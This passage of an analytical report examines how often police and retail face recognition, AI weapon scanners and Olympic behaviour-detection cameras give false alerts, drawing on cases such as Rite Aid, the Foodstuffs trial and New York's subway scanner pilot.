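Long lists make the problem worse. In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. Wilding reports that the man was 32nd on the list of suggested matches. The police were looking for one suspect, so unless he appeared on the list more than once, at least 31 of the first 32 faces belonged to other people.

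### Ten hours in a cell

In January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He told Wilding that he had never been there and had been working at the time. The officers handcuffed him, and he spent ten hours in a cell before detectives from Thames Valley Police interviewed him. When they showed him the suspect's picture and he asked whether it looked like him, they laughed at how little it did.

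He was in the database only because police had photographed him in 2021, when he was attacked on a night out and officers wrongly took him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the picture. Thames Valley Police later wrote that bias in the software may have contributed to his arrest. The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had made their own assessment of the images. If so, the human check the force cited in its defence had also failed, because it should have prevented the arrest.

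A false alert does far more harm here than in a stadium, so acting on one requires a higher probability that it is correct. The managers with a cost ratio of 20 could justify a two-minute stop at a probability of 5%. Ten hours is 300 times as long. If harm grew in proportion to time, and missing a burglar were as bad as missing a hooligan, they would need to be about 94% sure before they acted. The reviewer study gives no evidence that an investigator could become that sure by comparing two pictures after a search of millions of faces.

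A phone call to his employer might have settled the matter before anyone went to his door. Alibis, phone records and bank transactions are useful checks because they don't depend on appearance, so they work as well for a close lookalike as for anyone else.

### Arrests in the United States

American police have repeatedly arrested the wrong person after a facial recognition search. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. One was the 2023 arrest of Richard Dillon, after someone allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon said he had been more than 300 miles away. Police treated the match between his photograph and the suspect's image as the key evidence against him, even though his alibi should have made them doubt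 it. He was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others.

*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police there treating the candidates from a search as probable cause, the standard American officers must meet to make an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arresting the software's most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants governments to stop using face recognition. It is also hard to tell from news reports how often this happens, because searches that led officers to the right person rarely make the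 news.

Asking a witness does not necessarily help. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after a facial recognition search returned his driving licence photograph as a possible match. An investigator put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had only seen the theft on video. Even a witness who had seen the thief in person would have been quite likely to pick Williams, because the software had chosen his photograph for its likeness to the thief and the other faces in the line-up had not been chosen that way.

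Williams sued, and in the 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition search or a line-up that followed directly from one. They must first find independent evidence linking the person to the crime. This addresses the main weakness of the human check by requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face.

### What the inspectors found

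The police inspectorate's November 2026 report, requested by the Home Office, also covered how officers use search results. According to CaraComp's account of the findings, some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and did too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and they kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, as Thames Valley's case against Choudhury might suggest.

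The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had similar concerns. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator's audits found better compliance for live cameras than for database searches. The regulator asked for clearer records, more senior oversight and better training of the staff who use the software.

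Police who stop the wrong person in the street usually learn of the mistake within minutes, and the Metropolitan Police publish a count. But when a search suggests the wrong person, that person may never hear that software was involved. Choudhury found out only because he complained. About 216,000 searches returned at least one face in the year to March 2026. Because forces lack a record of what officers did next and whether the suggested person was the one in the picture, they cannot work out the precision of those searches or how many mistakes the human check caught.

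## Face recognition in shops: Rite Aid and New Zealand supermarkets

Shops that use live face recognition usually act on alerts without the police. Their own staff draw up the watchlist, check the alerts and decide whether to watch a shopper, ask them to leave or call emergency services. Two such programmes are publicly documented in detail because regulators investigated them. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in secret for about eight years with almost no checks. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, ran a seven-month trial under much stricter rules.

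### How Rite Aid built its watchlist

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued Rite Aid over the cameras. The company settled, so no court tested the allegations. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. But many of the allegations rest on the company's own data and internal messages, which makes them hard to dismiss.

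According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid listed people it believed had committed or attempted a crime in one of its shops, along with some people the police were looking for. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept their images indefinitely.

Many of the images were poor. Staff took them from security cameras and mobile phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video screen. Rite Aid's rules required even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but staff regularly broke them. One employee told the vendor that most of the pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the crimes happened at night.

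Rite Aid also never measured how often the software was wrong. It did not ask its first vendor for test results, although the contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and it did not count false alerts during the pilot. It made the same omission when it switched to a second vendor. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

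### One picture, 900 alerts

During one five-day period, a single image on Rite Aid's list caused more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles. Another image, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, caused more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them from shops in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts and marked every one of those as a bad match, but Rite Aid kept the image on the list.

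The Bronx image accounted for nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period, which implies more than 20,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks. The 130 shops were a majority of those with cameras, so fewer than 260 shops had cameras. The average shop with cameras therefore received at least seven alerts a week.

Nobody can calculate Rite Aid's precision, because between December 2019 and July 2020 staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts. They still recorded thousands of false alerts. In the same months, more than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had listed the person. A few shoplifters may travel that far, but in more than 2,000 cases the same image also triggered an alert at another shop so soon before or after that one person could hardly have been in both places.

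In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, false alerts clustered on a few passers-by who resembled someone on the list. At Rite Aid they also clustered on a few images. A blurred picture lacks the details that distinguish faces, so it can slightly resemble a great many people. This kind of error is easy to fix, because deleting one image would have removed a twentieth of the chain's alerts.

Sharing one list across the country increased the risk of false matches. Suppose a shop has 500,000 visits a year, including five by each of 200 known offenders. Targets then account for 1,000 visits, or one in 500, a much higher base rate than the stadium's one in 10,000. Suppose also that the software detects 80% of these visits and has a one in a million chance of wrongly matching a shopper with any one image. That false match rate is about 100 times higher than Corsight's software had in the laboratory,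 to allow for bad pictures.

| Watchlist | Images | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own offenders | 200 | 800 | 100 | 89% |
| The whole chain's offenders | 40,000 | about 800 | about 20,000 | 4% |

The chain's list is 200 times as long as a local list, so it produces 200 times as many false alerts. It adds few correct matches, because a shoplifter from the Bronx rarely visits a store in Los Angeles.

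### Whom Rite Aid scanned, and what staff did

About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with cameras were in other areas. Shops in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the cameras. Rite Aid gave priority to "urban" shops and those along public transport routes, and never considered who would bear the burden of that choice.

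The FTC announced that false alerts were also more likely in areas where black or Asian people were the largest group. The evidence in the complaint is slightly less direct, because it shows that alerts in those areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. Alerts for listed people with typically female names were also significantly more likely to have low scores. In one incident, the software matched a black woman with an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

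The staff could not have judged the alerts well, because the messages on their phones generally left out the score and their training, where it happened, mostly covered how to use the app. For most people on the list, employees were told to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Employees were first supposed to call out the person's name, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Even when told only to observe or serve the person, employees recorded asking people to leave more often than observing them.

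Shoppers complained that staff had accused them of theft in front of their children, colleagues or employers. Some had to leave without their medicines. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false alert, and her mother missed work because the child was so upset. These harms are far greater than that of the two-minute stop in the stadium. These shoppers did not know that software was involved, because Rite Aid told its employees not to reveal it.

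The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. According to the FTC, Rite Aid must have solid proof that any other automated biometric security system is accurate before using it. The company would then have to notify in writing each person it listed or acted against, answer their complaints, and shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were putting customers at risk.

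The ban changed little because Rite Aid had stopped using the cameras in 2020, was already bankrupt when it settled, and closed its last shops in 2025. The conditions are more useful, because they show what the regulator expects of other retailers. The duty to notify people is perhaps the most important, because a shopper who doesn't know she is on a list cannot ask anyone to correct it.

### Why New Zealand's supermarkets wanted the cameras

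Retailers argue that the same offenders keep coming back and harming shop workers. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) counts 7,257 harmful events in 2025 at the group's more than 300 shops, 5.9% more than in 2024. These include assaults, threats, robberies and burglaries, but also verbal abuse and banned people returning. Repeat offenders committed 47% of the retail crime the group recorded between 2023 and 2025, and 58% in the shops that now have face recognition cameras.

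Foodstuffs had tried more guards, more training and better shop layouts. Guards can recognise a returning offender only if they were on shift during the earlier offence and remember the person. According to Foodstuffs, the police do not attend thefts worth less than $1,000.

Its competitor Woolworths gives a similar reason. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that the chain began using the cameras in two Auckland shops after incidents with weapons such as knives and machetes rose by 360% in four years. An increase that large can start from a small number of incidents, but each one is still serious for the staff involved.

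This argument is strong for violent offenders and weaker for thieves. If missing a man who has threatened staff with a knife is 20 times as bad as wrongly approaching someone, staff should act on an alert that has a 5% chance of being right. If the person on the list once stole a packet of cheese, and a wrongful public accusation is ten times as bad as another stolen packet, staff should be at least 91% sure of the match before approaching.

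### 226 million scans

The Foodstuffs trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Each shop kept its own watchlist and did not share it. Staff could not list anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable, and two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The system deleted the images of people who did not match almost immediately. *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of findings by New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, gives the totals needed to calculate precision.

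| | Trial total |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| Alerts not confirmed | 534 |
| Precision, if all unconfirmed alerts were false | 69% |
| False alerts per million faces, on the same assumption | 2.4 |

Some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably correct, since a listed person could leave before two employees had compared the pictures. So precision was at least 69%, provided staff confirmed only true matches.

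The rate of 2.4 false alerts per million faces is slightly lower than the three to four per million of London's street cameras, but it counts repeated scans of the same person, who may pass several cameras on the way to the till. The 226 million scans in 25 shops over seven months come to about 42,000 faces per shop per day, which is more customers than any supermarket has. If each shop had 4,000 visits a day, which is a guess, the software scanned each shopper about ten times per visit on average, and the false alert rate would be about 25 per million visits, or one in 40,000. Visits are the fairer denominator because a retailer can make its rate per face look better by installing more cameras.

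In Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, the company's general counsel gives a different figure, claiming that with 1,742 alerts "we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". That can be true only if alerts that staff rejected count as successes, so the figure reasonably describes the whole process but not the software.

During the trial the shops raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%. *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025), a summary by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, says they did so after false alerts had harmed two people. The threshold is now 93%. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner describes this setting as the likelihood that the images match, and Foodstuffs calls it an accuracy level. Both descriptions are misleading, because the software scores how alike two pictures are, and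 that score can't be converted into a probability without knowing how many listed people visit the shop. If every alert had at least a 90% chance of being right, at most about 170 would have been false, but staff failed to confirm 534.

### How many shoppers did staff wrongly approach?

Staff approached somebody after about half of the alerts, or roughly 870 times. Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs had hired as the independent evaluator, found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, or about one in every 97 approaches. Staff asked two of the nine to leave.

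Foodstuffs had at first reported only one misidentification, along with four cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ, a consumer group, pointed out that these four were also wrong matches, which made five.

The number of wrong approaches may also be higher than nine. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post by Sagen for a civil liberties group, cites the regulator's full report for up to 13 cases in which the checking process failed. In another 104 cases, the shops' notes did not make clear whether the person was a match, whether staff had approached them, or both. Sagen adds these together and counts 117 failures, which goes too far because an unclear record does not show that someone was wrongly accused. If all 117 were wrong approaches, which is very unlikely, staff would have approached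 the wrong person about one time in eight. Better notes would have settled the question with almost no extra effort.

Foodstuffs blames all nine mistakes on people who did not follow the procedure, but employees seem to have been good at the job overall. If the 534 unconfirmed alerts were all false, staff stopped about 98% of false alerts from reaching a customer, compared with the 79% that volunteers caught in the hardest band of the reviewer study. Supermarket staff can look at height, build and clothes as well as a face. Because the list is short and local, they may also have dealt with the listed person before, whereas a Rite Aid employee in Los Angeles had never seen the person from the Bronx.

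According to Sagen, Scarlatti also judged that the cameras most likely increased the chance of staff wrongly approaching someone, because they led to more approaches.

### Did serious incidents fall?

Scarlatti estimated that the cameras cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%, which Foodstuffs now puts at about 115 incidents. That implies the 25 shops would otherwise have had about 720 incidents, and that each shop avoided one every six or seven weeks on average. Scarlatti attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching people and the rest to offenders staying away. On these figures, staff prevented one serious incident for about every 15 people they approached.

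If the estimate is right, the trial is easy to defend, because it avoided about 13 serious incidents for every shopper wrongly approached. Even with 117 wrong approaches, the ratio would be about one to one. The case for the cameras therefore depends less on the exact number of misidentifications than on whether the 16% estimate is right.

The design makes that uncertain. Scarlatti planned to compare shops with cameras to shops without them. According to Sagen, the shops without cameras lost enthusiasm and sent in less data, so the evaluation relied on how incidents changed over time. The shops were not a random sample either. If the 25 joined because they were having an unusually bad year, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, as it might have in Croydon. Poor reporting could also have hidden part of the effect, because shops that stop recording incidents look safer than they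 are.

Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* raised a separate doubt about an early claim that the trial had avoided 130 assaults and abuse incidents. Foodstuffs had reported 130 such incidents across its 320 shops in the six months to March 2024. It seems odd that the 25 trial shops could avoid as many incidents as all 320 recorded. Most likely, the evaluation counted much more than the published crime statistics did, including disorderly conduct. If so, the figures would not conflict, but many of the avoided incidents would have been less serious than an assault.

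Foodstuffs has kept using the cameras, and by July 2026 the evaluator estimated that they had prevented 369 serious incidents, a reduction of 13%. The estimate for the 22 months after the trial is about 254, or about 12 a month compared with 16 during the trial. The effect may be fading as offenders get used to the cameras, although the two estimates are too rough to be sure. Foodstuffs also reports 23% less shoplifting and 31% fewer breaches of bans. The fall in breaches is somewhat persuasive evidence that the cameras work, because cameras that help staff spot banned people should increase the number of breaches recorded.

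The regulator concluded that the trial was effective and lawful, but urged caution because the software was not developed for New Zealand's population. It could not rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people. According to Sagen, the shops did not record the ethnicity of the people they misidentified, so the trial cannot show whether there was such bias.

Other retailers are adopting face recognition without waiting for a better trial. Foodstuffs South Island began using the cameras in three Christchurch supermarkets in October 2025 and cited the North Island trial results as evidence that they work (Biometric Update, *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*). The 25 shops in the North Island trial were not chosen at random. The hardware chain Bunnings uses the cameras in 32 North Island shops (Local Matters, *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai*,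 2026) and will start using them in Australia in early 2027 (iTnews, *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*).

### When the shop is the judge

Many people on a police watchlist are wanted by a court or already convicted, whereas a shop lists someone because its staff think she stole or misbehaved. At Foodstuffs, two employees must reasonably believe, based on evidence, that the person meets the criteria, and they can list an offender for up to two years. If they misread the security footage, the software will correctly match an innocent person every time she returns, and each match will be logged as a true alert.

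The risk of a false alert also varies among regular customers. At one false alert in 40,000 visits, a weekly shopper would have about a 0.13% chance of a false alert in a year if her visits were independent. The risk is far higher for a woman who resembles someone on her local shop's list. She cannot easily avoid it, because most people need groceries and many live near only one or two supermarkets, whereas a passer-by may never pass the same police van twice.

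Foodstuffs staff review the list every three months and remove images that cause too many false alerts, which would have removed Rite Aid's Bronx picture. Customers can also ask a shop to take them off the list, but the request should give the date and time of the incident and explain what happened, which someone who was never involved in an incident cannot do. Even with these details, staff may remove people only in limited circumstances.

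Public opinion seems to favour the shops. Foodstuffs cites a survey of more than 1,000 New Zealand adults in which 79% accepted the cameras in shops even if they cut harm by less than 1%. Sagen notes that, according to the regulator's report, most people in a survey of the group's own customers would in principle have preferred more security staff. These results are compatible, since people may accept the cameras and still prefer another remedy, particularly if they do not expect the software to pick them out.

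### Facewatch and the shared British watchlist

British shops often buy access to a shared watchlist. Facewatch, which claims 99.98% accuracy, supplies chains including B&M, Home Bargains, Sports Direct and Spar, according to Retail Gazette. Sharing helps when a thief targets several shops on the same high street. But it also puts more images on each shop's list, and a customer wrongly listed by one shop can be flagged in others.

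In 2025, staff ordered Danielle Horan out of two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area because a shop had put her on a face recognition watchlist for stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll, which she had paid for. The software had identified her correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the mistake.

In Warren Rajah's case, the mistake came at a later step, when staff confused him with a person on the list who was also in the shop. According to Newswav, employees at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London approached Rajah on 27 January 2026, confiscated his shopping and told him to leave. Sainsbury's apologised and said there was no fault in the technology. That is probably correct, but the company's accuracy figure leaves out mistakes like this one, because the alert itself was true. Sending staff a clear picture of the person who has just walked in, and making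 them compare it with the shopper in front of them, would prevent most such mistakes.

Sainsbury's was using the system in seven shops at the time. By July it was in more than 55, with up to 200 planned by the end of 2026. In August the chain paused it in Dulwich, also in south London, after the system wrongly flagged a man as a shoplifter, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury’s pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (2026).

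Campaigners have been fighting Facewatch for years. *Supermarket chain under fire over its use of ‘Orwellian’ facial recognition technology* (Hearing, 2022) describes their criticism of the Southern Co-op chain for using the company's system. The Information Commissioner's Office investigated Facewatch and closed the case in March 2023, concluding that the company had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime. Facewatch had by then agreed to changes such as focusing on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences. As in New Zealand, the approval depended on who goes on the watchlist, which outsiders can't easily check afterwards.

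The strongest claim for the British system is that it deters thieves. SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reports that, according to the chain, 90% of the people the system identifies do not return. If this figure relies on the cameras to detect returns, it counts a listed person who comes back in a hat and escapes detection as someone who stayed away. It should also be compared with the figure for shops that have no cameras, since some thieves would not have returned anyway, and others may now steal from nearby shops.

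If the 90% figure is right, it also weakens the case for keeping people on the list for long, because 900 of every 1,000 images would only raise the false alert rate.

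## Weapon scanners, plate readers and cameras that look for suspicious behaviour

Face recognition cameras compare passers-by with photographs of particular people, but weapon scanners and behaviour cameras have no watchlist. Their software has to classify objects as guns or conduct as suspicious, and many harmless things look similar. A folding umbrella, like a gun, has a metal tube and a handle, and a traveller who leaves her suitcase for a minute to read the departure board acts as a bomber would.

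Good face recognition software rarely confuses strangers as much as weapon scanners confuse harmless objects with weapons. The Metropolitan Police's face recognition cameras have a likelihood ratio of more than 200,000, based on the laboratory's detection rate of 79% and London's false alert rate of one in 274,000. The weapon scanner that New York tried in its subway in 2024 had a ratio of 23 at most.

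Plate readers check number plates against a list of stolen and wanted cars, but each entry is a short string of characters that someone typed in, sometimes wrongly.

### How Evolv's gates work

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a gate called Express to stadiums, schools and hospitals. People walk between two pillars at a normal pace without emptying their pockets. The gate uses low-frequency technology, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Federal Trade Commission, 2024). Metal objects disturb an electromagnetic field between the pillars, and software classifies each disturbance as a possible weapon or as harmless. If the gate raises an alarm, a guard sees on a tablet roughly where the object is and searches that spot.

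Ordinary metal detectors respond to almost any sizeable piece of metal, so airports make passengers take out their keys. Evolv marketed its software as able to ignore keys and find guns.

The operator chooses a sensitivity setting, which works like the threshold in face recognition. A large handgun disturbs the field a lot, but a knife contains less metal and may disturb it no more than a laptop. A gate set to ignore laptops will miss many knives. According to the FTC, a student got a seven-inch knife into a school with Evolv gates in October 2022 and stabbed another student. Staff then changed the setting to catch more knives, and half of the scans produced false alarms. In a school of 1,000 pupils, that would mean 500 searches every morning, or about four hours of work at 30 seconds each.

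In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv over claims that its gates could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. Evolv agreed to a settlement, which the FTC asked a court to approve in its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the order bars unsupported claims about detection, false alarms and how the gates compare with metal detectors. The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It sets no minimum performance for the gates.

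### 2,749 scans in the subway

Mayor Eric Adams launched a 30-day trial of the gates in July 2024, while civil liberties lawyers threatened to sue over searches they considered unconstitutional, according to ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*. By late August he was calling the programme "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. The police published the results two months later in a four-sentence statement.

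Officers made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, about 91 a day. City Limits reports 12 knives found, no guns and 118 false alarms. The table compares these results with those from a city-run hospital in the Bronx that installed Evolv gates in 2022. The hospital's figures come from records obtained by the news site Hell Gate and reported in techyes' *Evolv technologies ai gun scanners nyc subway*.

| | Bronx hospital, seven months | Subway, 30 days |
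|---|---|---|
| Scans | 194,000 | 2,749 |
| Alarms | 50,000 | 130 |
| False alarms | about 42,500 | 118 |
| False alarms as a share of scans | 22% | 4.3% |
| Weapons found on civilians | 295 | 12 |
| Precision, any weapon on a civilian | 0.6% | 9% |
| Precision, guns | at most 0.6% | 0% |

Most of the hospital's true alarms were for police officers, who are allowed to carry guns, so only one alarm in 170 was for a civilian with a weapon. Results in the two places may differ because the gates were on different settings or because people bring different things to a hospital. Neither set of figures shows which explanation is right.

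The subway results led to the same argument as the early face recognition trials in London. The police divided the false alarms by all the scans and reported a false positive rate of 4.29%. An opinion piece published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York, put the rate at 90% because 118 of the 130 alarms were false.

About one rider in 230 had a knife that the gate found, a much higher share than the one face in 1,600 that matches the watchlist on London's streets. Even with this higher base rate, the false alert rate would have had to be below 0.44%, a tenth of what it was, for most alarms to be true.

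The New York subway trial provides almost no evidence about how well the scanners detect guns. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect gate would have had a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans, so finding none was the most likely result whether or not the gates worked. Sending officers through with test guns would have been more informative. On the same assumption, only one alarm in about 430 would be for a gun. Anyone carrying a gun also had an obvious reason to refuse a scan, and ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police did not say how many riders refused.

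The subway has about 3.4 million rides on a weekday. If every rider went through a gate like this one, there would be nearly 150,000 false alarms a day. At one minute each, clearing them would take about 300 officers working full shifts, not counting staff waiting at the gates between alarms. When the results came out, the police had not signed a contract with Evolv, and the city's Department of Investigation was looking into the pilot.

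### A bag check or a drawn gun

A precision of 9% is a smaller problem at a stadium than in a subway. With 50,000 spectators and a false alert rate of 4.3%, guards would make about 2,150 needless searches. At 30 seconds each, these would take about 18 hours, compared with more than 400 hours to search everyone by hand. Although most of its alerts are false, the gate is useful because it lets guards skip most searches, provided it does not miss many weapons. Most subway riders would otherwise have walked straight to the train, so each false alarm there added a police search instead of replacing one.

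The rule for acting on an alert leads to a similar conclusion. With about ten false alarms for each knife, a search is justified if missing a knife is at least ten times as bad as searching a harmless person's bag. Many people would accept that trade-off for a quick look by a polite guard. The case for searching is weaker if the knives were ordinary pocketknives, and the police gave few details about them. A police search is also more intrusive than a search by a steward. OECD's *AI Weapon Scanners in NYC Subway Yield False Positives* (2024) lists the pilot as an AI incident because the false alarms led to invasive searches.

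The same error rate becomes dangerous when armed police respond to the alerts. In October 2025, software that looks for guns in camera footage flagged a student outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him. He had been holding a crisp packet. The school district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and passed it on.

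Gunmen at schools are extremely rare. Suppose one school in 1,000 has a gunman on its grounds in a given year, which is probably too high, and the software produces one false alert per school per year. If police responded to every alert, they would answer about 1,000 false alerts for each real gunman. Missing a gunman is so terrible that someone might still want every alert checked, but a person can start by looking at the picture, which takes seconds. That step worked in Baltimore County, where the harm came from sending the police anyway.

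### Algorithmic cameras at the Paris Olympics

France has the best public evaluation of behaviour cameras. A 2023 law allowed police and transport operators to test software on live footage of large events. Midy (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, lists the eight things the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusion into a closed area, someone on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. The law banned face recognition. The software could only draw an operator's attention to a camera, and the operator decided what to do.

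*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the official Comité d'évaluation, reports results for the Wintics software used by the Paris police, the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP. The results cover the 2024 Olympics and, for the police, the Paralympics.

| Event | Operator | Alerts | False | Alerts the operator found useful |
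|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | Paris police | 401 | 42 (10%) | not given separately |
| Crowd density | RATP | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Intrusion | RATP | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 3 (43%) | not given separately |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| Abandoned objects | RATP | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |

The software was good at detecting events defined by geometry, such as a person crossing a line or many people in a small space, but bad at detecting those that required interpreting a scene. Station furniture caused 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects, and reflections, puddles or patches of light caused 35. Other systems in the trial flagged car headlights and illuminated signs as fires, and in Cannes the software flagged a pavement as a person lying on the ground.

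The committee found that the software sometimes classified people who were sitting still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. It published no count of these errors, so the size of the disparity is unknown.

The last column matters more than the one before it. The committee distinguishes technically wrong alerts from correct but pointless ones, such as an alert for a maintenance worker who is supposed to be on the tracks. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects, 81 were for cleaning equipment. RATP's software was technically right about 75% of the time across the three event types, but operators sent only 14 of its 2,085 alerts, about one in 150, to the security control room.

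The committee reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were true, but this is inconsistent with the experiment's totals. It would require at least 684 correct intrusion alerts, and the whole 56-day experiment produced only 660. The 80% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the system's precision, though the overall pattern does not depend on it.

Video has no natural equivalent of "people scanned", so false alerts have to be counted per camera instead of per person. RATP ran up to 300 video feeds for 20 days and had 516 technically false alerts, or about one per camera every 12 days. At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, the city tried software from another company, Videtics, on 17 cameras. It raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about 170 per camera per day. Alarms averaged two a minute, day and night, with one officer at a time on duty to handle them. The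 officers processed 25,639 alarms, none of which required sending anyone to the scene.

Cannes later placed its cameras lower, raised the alert threshold and spent longer on set-up. At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' rifles, which it had missed in May, as well as children's toy pistols. Officers on the ground made one check as a result, of a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

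### Few interventions, and few counts of misses

Interventions were also rare elsewhere. The committee counts one by the Paris police and four by SNCF during the Olympic and Paralympic Games. It attributes this partly to the enormous police presence, since officers posted at an entrance can see for themselves when someone walks through it. The software was most useful in places without officers, such as a large, uninhabited island next to the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. On one day it detected two police patrols that had entered the closed zone there. The police checked at the committee's request and found that no other patrols had entered that day.

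That check is one of very few attempts to count misses. The committee regretted that operators had not tested the software by having staff leave bags or stage intrusions. Without such tests, a low number of false alerts can simply be the result of a high threshold. RATP set the speed at which the software would flag a crowd movement so high that it had no alerts of that kind during the Olympics.

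There is still a reasonable case for the cameras. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to monitor them, so without software almost nobody watches most of the footage. Dismissing a false alert takes an operator a few seconds and does not affect the passenger. The committee described the system's operational value as limited but real, and RATP reported that the system halved the time from an alert to an intervention.

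The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the cameras, the Constitutional Council struck out a first extension of the experiment in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the experiment to the end of 2027.

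La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes the latest step, a public order law that continues the experiment to 2030. Authorities can now use the software not only at events but also around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. A permit can last three months instead of one, and authorities can renew it for as long as the threat lasts.

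Away from the Games, fewer police are on the spot, so the software has more chance to notice something officers would miss. But an ordinary day at an ordinary building also has fewer real incidents, so a smaller share of the alerts will matter.

### Cameras that look for shoplifters

Several companies sell software that searches shop footage for gestures that suggest theft, such as slipping something into a pocket or bag. Veesion is the best known in France. Staff get a short clip and decide whether to act.

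No independently measured error rates appear to have been published for any shoplifting detection system. The French member of parliament Paul Midy, who sponsored a bill to legalise such software, presented it partly as a chance to evaluate what the technology adds. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale would have made the legalisation an experiment lasting until the end of 2031. La Quadrature du Net reports that parliament left a similar provision out of the 2026 law, and that shops still use the software widely even though France's highest administrative court and its data protection regulator consider it illegal.

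Without measurements, we can still estimate how accurate the software would have to be. If one shop visit in 10,000 involves a theft, as roughly estimated earlier, and the software catches 80% of thefts and wrongly flags one honest visit in 100, then 10,000 visits would produce about 100 false alerts and an average of 0.8 true ones. If staff watched the clips and rejected 95 of the false alerts and none of the true ones, they would still wrongly suspect about six customers for each thief caught. In a shop where one visit in 200 involves a theft, the same software would produce 40 true alerts and about 100 false ones per 10,000 visits, before staff watched any clips.

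One in 100 may be too pessimistic, but customers put phones, gloves and shopping lists in their pockets all the time, and many carry their groceries in their own bags. Unlike a face match, the clip can show exactly what the customer did, but it can't show whether she intends to pay. Staff can find that out only by waiting to see what she does at the till, so the alert is useful only if they keep watching her until then.

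### How a plate reader leads to an armed stop

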